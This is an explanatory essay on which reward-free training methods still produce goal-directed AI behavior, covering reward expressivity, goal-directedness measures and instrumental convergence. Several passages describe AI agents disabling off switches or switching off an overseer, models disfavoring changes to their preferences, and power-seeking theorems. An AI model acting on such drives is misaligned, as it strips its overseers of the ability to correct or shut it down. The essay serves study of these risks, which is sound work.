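# Which Ways of Training AI Without a Scalar Reward Still Produce Goal-Directed Behavior

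## What a reward signal is, and what training looks like without one

Reinforcement learning lets an AI system act, scores the results with a single number called the reward, and adjusts the system so that its later actions earn more reward. Most arguments that AI systems will pursue goals, gather power or chase high scores begin with an agent trained entirely in this way.

Developers also use methods that involve no such reward. Imitation learning copies recorded actions. Self-supervised prediction fills in missing pieces of data, such as the next word of a text. Pairwise preference learning fits a system to people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Energy-based models assign every possible configuration a number, which is low when the parts fit together, and produce outputs by searching for configurations with low numbers. In active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience,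 an agent acts to make its observations match those its model expects or prefers. Behavior is goal-directed if it is best explained by an outcome it tends to bring about, including by another route when the usual one is blocked. Whether these methods still produce such behavior depends partly on what a reward is and what is missing without one.

### The reinforcement learning loop

At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. The policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. It is usually a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, or parameters. The same scheme fits a language model. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which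 is a word or part of a word.

A chess program might earn 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Giving up a queen earns nothing at the time, yet it can be the best move on the board. The agent therefore maximizes the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps after the next one counts about 35% as much.

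The reward signal scores the action the agent took but doesn't identify the correct one, so the agent has to try different actions. The reward for an action can also come long after the agent took it.

### The reward hypothesis and its limits

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. Later work identified cases where the hypothesis fails.

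In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that in some environments there are tasks no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward, the standard kind, depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always right, always up, always down), and no Markov reward ranks those four above all others.

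A smaller example has two states with two actions each, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Two policies do this: action 1 then action 2, or 2 then 1. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so choosing action 1 twice is also optimal, which the task forbids. A Markov reward can't express this task because the worth of an action depends on what the agent does in the other state, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that. Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible tasks under nearly every setting they tried.

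Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions. They treat a goal as a preference over histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a Markov reward can express it if and only if the preference meets five axioms:

- Completeness: the preference ranks any two options, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: it contains no cycles.
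- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor, which becomes the discount for that step.

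Some ordinary goals violate these axioms. "Deliver as much as possible while keeping average energy use under a limit" can violate independence and continuity. A goal that penalizes variable results can violate the fifth axiom, because the best next action depends on what the agent has already received. Including more of the past in the state fixes this. Completeness excludes goals whose parts cannot be compared, a restriction that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also stresses. Using several reward numbers instead of one relaxes the limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of reward numbers can pick it out.

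All these results concern what a reward can describe, not which kinds of training produce goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning until someone connects it to a preference over behavior, and different reward functions can stand for the same preference. An observer may therefore be able to write down a reward that fits the behavior of a system trained without one, but the fit would be little evidence of how the behavior arose.

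### Every method lowers a number

Training without a reward still uses a score. Nearly every modern network learns by gradient descent. A program computes a number called the loss, works out how the loss would change with each parameter (the gradient), and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Predictors, imitators and game-playing agents all learn this way. The important difference is whether the number scores the consequences of the system's own actions.

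The formulas make the difference visible. Let $x$ be a situation or a question and $y$ the system's response. Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward, and it does so by following the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Imitation learning lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the response in the record. Its parameters move along

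$$-\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\,\big]$$

Both expressions contain the direction that makes a response more likely. In the first, the response comes from the current policy and is weighted by its reward. In the second, the response comes from a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and every example has the same weight. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) likewise defines the imitation loss as an average over the demonstrator's recorded state-action pairs, so no term in it depends on what would happen if the system acted.

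The two can still be made to look alike. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, studied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the further training of a language model to reproduce example responses, and rewrote its gradient as a policy gradient:

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

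The "reward" here is 1 if the system's response exactly matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise, and the formula divides it by the probability of the response. If the system gives the recorded response a 1% chance, it would produce that response once in a hundred tries on average, and the formula would count it a hundred times. These two factors cancel, so the response's overall weight doesn't depend on how often the system would produce it.

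This reward also gives no credit for results. If a student model finds a valid proof that differs from the one in the dataset, a grader that checks proofs gives it full reward, while the matching rule gives it zero. Wu and colleagues call the rewriting a theoretical lens, but it led them to a better training rule. Removing the division raised one small model's average mathematics score by 15.66 points over its starting level, compared with 2.09 for ordinary SFT. A model trained with the new rule still learns only from recorded solutions.

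The boundary between imitation and reward-based training blurs when a model imitates its own successes. A developer can let a model attempt a task many times, discard the failures and train it to imitate the remaining attempts. Each step uses an imitation loss, but what the model imitates depends on the outcomes of its own actions. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that if the developer collects fresh attempts after every update, the procedure becomes REINFORCE, a classic policy gradient algorithm. The name of the loss therefore doesn't reliably show whether training used a reward signal, and one has to check where the data came from.

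The table applies that test to the five methods in their basic forms, with reinforcement learning for comparison.

| Method | Data it needs | What its training number measures | Do the system's own actions affect that number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The system's own attempts, each with a reward | How well the attempts turned out | Yes |
| Imitation learning | Recorded actions of a demonstrator | Mismatch with the recorded actions | No, if the record is fixed |
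| Self-supervised prediction | Text, images or other raw data | How improbable the model found the missing piece | No, if the data are fixed |
| Pairwise preference learning | Pairs of outputs, with a judgment of which is better | Disagreement with the judgments | No for a fixed set of pairs; yes if people keep judging the system's new outputs |
| Energy-based models | Examples of compatible configurations, often with incompatible ones for contrast | Whether the compatible ones get lower energy | Not through their effects on the world; the search for low energy comes when the model answers |
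| Active inference | A stream of observations, plus a model of which ones to expect or prefer | Mismatch between the observations and the model | Yes, because actions change what the agent observes |

Preference learning covers several set-ups. Direct preference optimization, a common method for language models, can train on a fixed set of preference pairs. In the preference-based reinforcement learning that Abel and colleagues describe, the agent acts in an environment and receives preferences over its behavior instead of numbers, so the consequences of its actions feed back into its training. Active inference has no quantity called reward, but it has the same answer as reinforcement learning in the table's last column. It is the only one of the five methods designed so that actions affect the number being optimized.

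### The off-switch example

A small example lets us compare the methods directly. It is based on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this remark into a formal model of a robot that can disable its own off switch.

In this version, a robot must fetch a cup of coffee, and its off switch is on the route. If the robot walks past the switch, half the time someone presses it and the coffee never arrives. If the robot disables the switch first, the coffee always arrives. People have also steered the robot by hand, and their runs were recorded. In 20 of every 100 runs, they disabled the switch and got coffee each time. In the other 80, they walked the robot past the switch, and it fetched the coffee in 40 and was shut down in 40.

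Now train the robot by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each coffee and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the probability that it disables the switch. The expected reward per run is

$$J = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p}{2}$$

A robot that started with the human habit, $p = 0.2$, would deliver 0.6 coffees per run on average. Raising $p$ increases that average, up to one coffee per run at $p = 1$.

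The policy gradient finds its way there from the robot's own trials. Let a single parameter $\theta$ set the probability through the usual S-shaped curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. A run in which the robot disables the switch earns 1 and pushes $\theta$ up by $1-p$. A run in which it walks past and delivers also earns 1, and pushes $\theta$ down by $p$. A run that ends in a shutdown earns 0 and has no effect. Weighting each kind of run by its frequency gives

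$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)\,p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)$$

This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so training drives the robot toward disabling the switch every time. A reward for coffee alone produces this behavior, with no term for the switch or for staying on.

A penalty for disabling the switch changes the answer only if it is large. If the penalty is $c$ and someone presses the switch with probability $q$, disabling it is the better choice whenever $c < q$, which here means any penalty below half the value of a coffee. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a similar trade-off, with a button that disables the interruption but lies on a longer path. In the version in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the chance of interruption is 50%, an uninterrupted run along the short path scores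 42, and the detour to the button scores 38. The detour scores higher on average unless an interrupted run scores at least 34, and a robot stopped short of its goal scores far less than that.

Trained agents can learn to switch off whoever interrupts them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a "child" agent that earns one reward of its own and another for serving the requests of a "mother". The child can switch her off to end her interruptions. When its own reward was set at 6, the child frequently switched her off in all five training runs of each version in which she could stop it. In the versions built on correction, the probability that it switched her off rounded to zero.

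The result for the coffee robot also depends on the presses being random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot facing random presses never does better by leaving the switch alone. The robot does have an incentive to leave the switch alone if the person presses only when its plan would be bad for her and it is unsure whether the plan would be, because it can then learn from a press. The coffee robot can't learn anything useful from a press, because its reward fixes the value of a coffee at 1 whatever the person does.

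## What counts as goal-directed behavior and how it is measured

To say that the coffee robot "wants" to deliver coffee can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Prediction: assuming a goal helps an observer predict what the system does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, an observer may credit a system with beliefs and desires whenever doing so predicts its behavior well.
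- Rerouting: the system still brings about the outcome when something blocks its usual route.
- Representation: something inside the system stands for the goal and helps select its actions.

A thermostat set to 20 °C passes the prediction test, because an observer can predict when the heater will run by assuming that the thermostat wants the room at 20 °C, although a wiring diagram would allow the same prediction. The thermostat also represents its goal in a minimal sense, through the position of its dial. But it can reach that goal only by running the heater. If an open window cools the room, it runs the heater for longer, and if the heater breaks, it keeps closing the same switch.

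A chess program passes all three tests inside the game. Its code defines checkmate, and if the opponent blocks one attack, the program searches for another. It may pass none of them outside the game, because a program that searches only over legal chess moves can't choose an action that would stop someone from unplugging it.

A sleepwalker might go to the kitchen and fill the kettle, as she does every morning. We could predict each step by assuming she wants tea, but if someone has moved the kettle, she may pour the water onto the counter. Psychologists would call this a habit. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) explains that habits run automatically and depend little on the value of the result, while goal-directed behavior involves selecting actions by their outcomes. Watching the sleepwalker can't settle whether her brain represents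 the tea.

Behavior is goal-directed only if attributing a goal to the system helps predict what it does, and the system finds another route to that goal when the first is blocked. The system doesn't need an internal representation of the goal. Prediction alone is too weak a test because a sleepwalker could pass it without being able to change course around an obstacle. Similarly, a system that has copied the actions of goal-directed people might look as purposeful as they do until something in its surroundings changes.

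### The coherence argument

One well-known argument concludes that any sufficiently advanced AI will pursue goals. If it succeeded, the choice of training method would hardly matter. It has four steps:

1. An agent whose preferences break certain consistency rules will sometimes choose a course of action that leaves it worse off for certain.
2. A sufficiently advanced agent will not do that, so its preferences will obey the rules.
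3. An agent that obeys the rules acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, where a utility function gives every outcome a number.
4. An agent that maximizes expected utility pursues goals.

The third step is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Its rules are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, which also appear among the conditions for expressing a goal as a reward. Preferences between gambles obey these rules if and only if some utility function $U$ exists such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher value of

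$$U(L) = \sum_i p_i\, U(o_i),$$

where the gamble $L$ yields outcome $o_i$ with probability $p_i$.

The usual argument for the first step is the money pump. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to this way of thinking about advanced AI, opens with an example about pizza toppings. Suppose an agent prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. If it starts with onion, it will pay to swap to mushroom, then to pineapple, then back to onion, ending with the pizza it started with and three cents less.

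*There are no coherence theorems* argues that money-pump conclusions, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. One example is the money-pump argument for completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to rank any two options. Suppose an agent has a trip to Rome and can't rank it against a new bicycle. A trader offers it the bicycle for the trip, and then a slightly worse trip for the bicycle. An agent that accepts both offers ends up worse off, but it can avoid this without complete preferences by remembering the trip it gave up and refusing anything worse.

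The best-known objection concerns the fourth step. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximizing some utility function implies nothing about goals, because all behavior does it. Take any system, and let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action. Define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system would take action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

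For any system, we can define a utility function that its current behavior maximizes. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. A trader can't use it as a money pump either, because it has no preferences to exploit.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but finds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Shah's point is that the theorem doesn't show that an agent cares about outcomes. If an agent already does, it has a reason to become more consistent, because circular trades waste resources it could use to achieve the outcomes it wants.

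Reinforcement learning gives some grounds for the missing premise that a system cares about outcomes, because reward scores the results of actions. An imitation loss does not score results, so the coherence argument alone gives no reason to expect an imitator to care about outcomes. Any such reason has to come from evidence about the particular system.

### Whether models' choices fit a utility function

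Shah's construction works because its utility function can refer to the system's own actions. A utility function over outcomes alone may not fit the system's behavior, so finding one that fits is informative. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and required it to answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

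They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean, written $\mu_x$ for outcome $x$, with variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict how often a model prefers $x$ to $y$, they divided the gap between the two means by the spread of the difference:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution then turns $z$ into a probability. At $z = 0$ the model is equally likely to choose either outcome, and at $z = 1$ it should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. These utilities predicted comparisons left out of the fit better in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the pizza preferences, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce.

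Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Simple classifiers could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models.

One experiment by Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value some states as means to an end. In each of 20 small scenarios, one starting state made a good outcome more likely than another did. Larger models were more likely to value the starting states as if they were steps toward the outcomes. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. The larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, although the researchers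 note that this doesn't show active resistance to change.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The models' answers are consistent, but a system can answer consistently without pursuing anything. People often write about which things are better than others, so a model that predicts their text well could reproduce a fairly stable ranking. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data explains why the utilities of large models converge. Pooling the answers from both orders of the options also hides one kind of inconsistency, since a model that always answers "A" comes out as indifferent between all outcomes. The test also records only what a model says it would choose, such as which painting it would save, and doesn't show whether it would act on that choice.

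### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula for behavior. The formula, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better an observer predicts a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a utility function $U$ than by guessing at random.

The observer must allow for clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. For each level of success, the measure therefore takes the most random policy that reaches that level, which avoids any further assumption about how the agent behaves. For a single decision, these policies have the form

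$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s]\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',s]\big)}$$

At $\beta = 0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score of a policy $\pi$ comes from the value of $\beta$ that predicts it best:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\big],$$

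where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. For a sequence of decisions, the terms add up.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes toward the side with cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting $\pi_\beta$ also does so 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Random guessing gets $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

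The coffee robot gives the same numbers. If it disables the switch every time, it scores 0.69 with respect to coffee. A robot with the human drivers' habits disables the switch in 20% of runs and scores 0.19, even though it delivers less coffee than a robot that chooses at random (0.6 cups per run versus 0.75). The best-fitting $\beta$ is negative, as if the robot were avoiding coffee, but the drivers may simply have ignored the switch. MacDermott and colleagues don't give the measure a sign, though they note that a minus sign could mark such cases. A positive score therefore means only that a goal, or its opposite, predicts the behavior better than chance.

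If the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure takes the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. If that class includes functions of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the top score, which is Shah's problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the actions, such as where the cheese ends up. A system always scores zero for variables it can't affect. Excluding actions also limits how useful the measure is for a chatbot, because the text a chatbot writes is its actions.

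They ran tests in a small grid world where an agent must reach a target beside a cliff. As they made the target area larger, the best policy's goal-directedness score for reaching it went down. When many policies reach a goal, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, block the trivial answer in another way. They ask how likely a policy $\pi_0$ is to arise as a near-optimal policy for some randomly drawn reward function, compared with a random draw from all policies:

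$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{near-optimal for a random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{drawn at random})}$$

Fitting one odd utility function does not by itself raise a policy's score. A stricter version of the measure uses reward functions that give reward in only a few places, which favors policies that look far ahead. In simulated environments with ten states, high-scoring policies tended to avoid standing still and to keep more states within reach. Theorems on power-seeking also associate these features with optimal policies.

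MEG measures how well a goal predicts behavior in the situations that actually occur, so the sleepwalker would score well in an unchanged kitchen. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment and watching how the system responds, as the rerouting test does, could separate true goals from spurious ones.

### Separating effort from ability

A poor result can come from a lack of skill as well as from a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

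$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

Here $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the average from acting at random, and $R_c$ is the best average any policy with the model's level of ability could reach. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it failed the task. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

They tested this in Blocksworld, a simulated table of blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall on average, and a tower of the two tallest is 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers that average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is $(16.5-15)/(17-15) = 0.75$.

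To find out what a model's skills would allow, the researchers gave it each part of the task separately. They recorded, for example, how accurately it measured a block when that was its only job. A simulation then combined these results into the performance to expect from full effort. Besides the tower, there were three other tasks:

- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible;
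- dividing them and then building the towers, while 20% of actions went wrong at random and scraps of Wikipedia text interrupted;
- doing all this without knowing the heights in advance.

The study covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced them. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common failing was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a worse arrangement.

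The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter hurt, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its skills allowed.

The score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that fine-tuning has taught to keep its answers short may measure less carefully, which can look like a lack of goal-directedness. All eight models had also gone through several stages of training, so the results can't show which kind of training produced the effort.

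### Looking inside the network

An agent pursuing a goal may also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings, like someone who walks to where the station used to be. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to detect such cases by combining behavior with evidence from inside the model. Their agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. It saw the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time.

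The behavioral tests gave mostly good evidence of a goal. The agent made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the door was removed, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

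To see what the agent might believe, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered an imprecise map, with about 70% of cells identified correctly. Even in the largest grids, they placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that inaccurate internal maps explain a substantial share of the failures.

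Part of that figure may be due to chance, since with only four possible moves, a wrong map will sometimes match the move the agent made. The agent's moves also fit the real grid more often than they fit the decoded map, at about 87% against 82.5%, so the probes missed some of what guided the agent.

Other probes tested for plans. They predicted the model's next action correctly 66% of the time after it had reasoned about its move, compared with 25% for guessing. They predicted five actions in a row correctly at most about 7% of the time, which is still far above chance.

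A network can contain information that it doesn't use. To test whether this one used the information they found, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the agent's choices only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at a few positions in the text. The study therefore offers fairly good evidence of rerouting within a small world, and weaker evidence that a stored goal drives the behavior.

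### World models and goals

An agent may need an internal model of the world to pursue many goals. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proved this for agents that can carry out a wide range of instructions. For these agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an agent doesn't need such a model because the world is its own best model.

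In their set-up, the agent receives a goal, such as "reach state A, then state B", and acts on it. The environment has finitely many states, all of them reachable from one another, and its rules stay fixed. The agent sees the current state in full. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. A world model here means an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in one state leads to another. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices alone determine such an estimate. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ large, its error is of order

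$$|\hat P - P| \sim \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

The more reliable the agent is and the longer the tasks it can handle, the more accurate the world model must be.

The proof extracts the model by making the agent choose between two mutually exclusive goals. For example, suppose a version of the coffee robot will walk past its off switch 100 times, and someone restarts it after each press. It must aim for either "at most $k$ shutdowns" or "more than $k$", and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent robot chooses "at most $k$" once $k$ reaches 50. An observer who varies $k$ can find where the choice changes and infer that the chance of a press is about one half, without ever watching anyone press the switch.

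The theorem doesn't assume that the agent obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules, which Richens and colleagues say current agents break. That claim seems to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' findings, although an agent could give nearly consistent answers about outcomes and still break the rules elsewhere. The theorem also doesn't cover every agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that depend only on its next step without its choices revealing anything about the environment's probabilities.

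A system with a world model need not pursue goals. Planning combines a world model with a goal to produce a policy, and the same model works equally well for opposite goals. A robot could contain an excellent simulator of its surroundings and still move at random, because nothing connects the simulator to its motors. A system that predicts accurately may therefore have much of the knowledge it would need to pursue a goal, but it may not favor any outcome over another.

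## When a goal brings drives for survival, resources and control

The coffee robot learns to disable its off switch because it can't deliver coffee once it's off. A robot that watered plants or sorted mail would have the same reason to stay on. An instrumental drive is a tendency toward something useful for many goals, such as staying on. The instrumental convergence thesis is that capable systems with very different goals will share a few of these drives.

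### The instrumental convergence thesis

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep others from modifying their goals. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its best-known form, which we can set out as an argument:

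1. A system pursues a goal that lies at least partly in the future.
2. For a wide range of goals and situations, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and gains abilities and resources.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system recognizes this and acts on it.
4. Therefore, many intelligent systems are likely to seek survival, stable goals, abilities and resources, whatever their final goals are.

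The argument does not depend on how the system got its goal. If imitation learning produced a system that pursued goals, the argument would apply to it just as it does to one trained on rewards. The argument gives no reason to expect these drives in a system that has no goal.

Bostrom stresses that a system can have a reason to survive without valuing survival for its own sake. He finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge, and people have no urge to file tax returns even though doing so helps with many of their goals. For software, he considers keeping the same goal more fundamental than survival, since a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops. But an agent might still change its goals in some cases, for example by adopting a goal of honoring its commitments so that others would be willing to make deals with it.

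### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the thesis for agents that act optimally. A small case shows the idea. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Going left switches it off for good. Going right takes it to a corridor, from which it must enter one of three rooms and stay there. There are four possible end states, and we draw a reward for each one independently from the same continuous distribution. The robot cares only about its average reward in the long run, so it heads for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be that state, and three of them lie to the right:

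$$P(\text{going right is best}) = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

With $n$ rooms instead of three, the probability is $n/(n+1)$.

The rewards don't have to be independent. Suppose they are any four different numbers, such as 9, 4, 1 and 0. Of the 24 ways to assign them to the end states, 18 put the 9 in a room. Turner and colleagues say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards we start from, at least as many of these reshufflings favor the claim as oppose it. Their general theorem relies on the same symmetry. If the futures available after one move include a relabeled copy of those available after another, the move with more futures is optimal for most reward functions.

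They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the best return available from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has power 1/2, the average of one draw, and the corridor has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

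The agent prefers going right only if it gives weight to future rewards. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next state's reward counts, so the corridor and the switched-off state are equally likely to be the better choice.

The theorem is about reward functions, but its random reward represents an observer's uncertainty about what the agent is trying to achieve, and need not be a signal that anyone used in training. The result would apply equally to a planning program whose goal a programmer typed in.

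### From optimal to retargetable systems

Real systems are not optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In one example, a procedure with six settings chooses A at the first and B at the other five, although it isn't optimizing anything. The result doesn't apply to a procedure that chooses A at every setting, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

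When one set of outcomes is larger than another, a retargetable procedure ends up in the larger set for most settings. In many environments, the larger set consists of outcomes in which the agent survives, because a dead agent can't do anything. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) adds that useful training processes are often retargetable, and that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake.

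This condition can also cover imitation learning, since a developer can redirect an imitator by giving it different recordings. But the result is a count of possible settings, and developers don't choose recordings at random. If a coffee robot copies human drivers who disabled the switch in 20% of runs, it will disable the switch in 20% of its own runs, no matter how many other recordings would have taught it to do so more often.

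### Objections and replies

The second premise of the argument, that survival and resources are useful, doesn't establish that a system will seek them, because useful things can still not be worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial reply. If one position gives an agent more power than another in every respect, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

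Gallow also tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single decision between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, it leans toward those that leave less to chance. Over a series of decisions, it also leans toward keeping its desires and toward acts that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or resources. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias toward keeping desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

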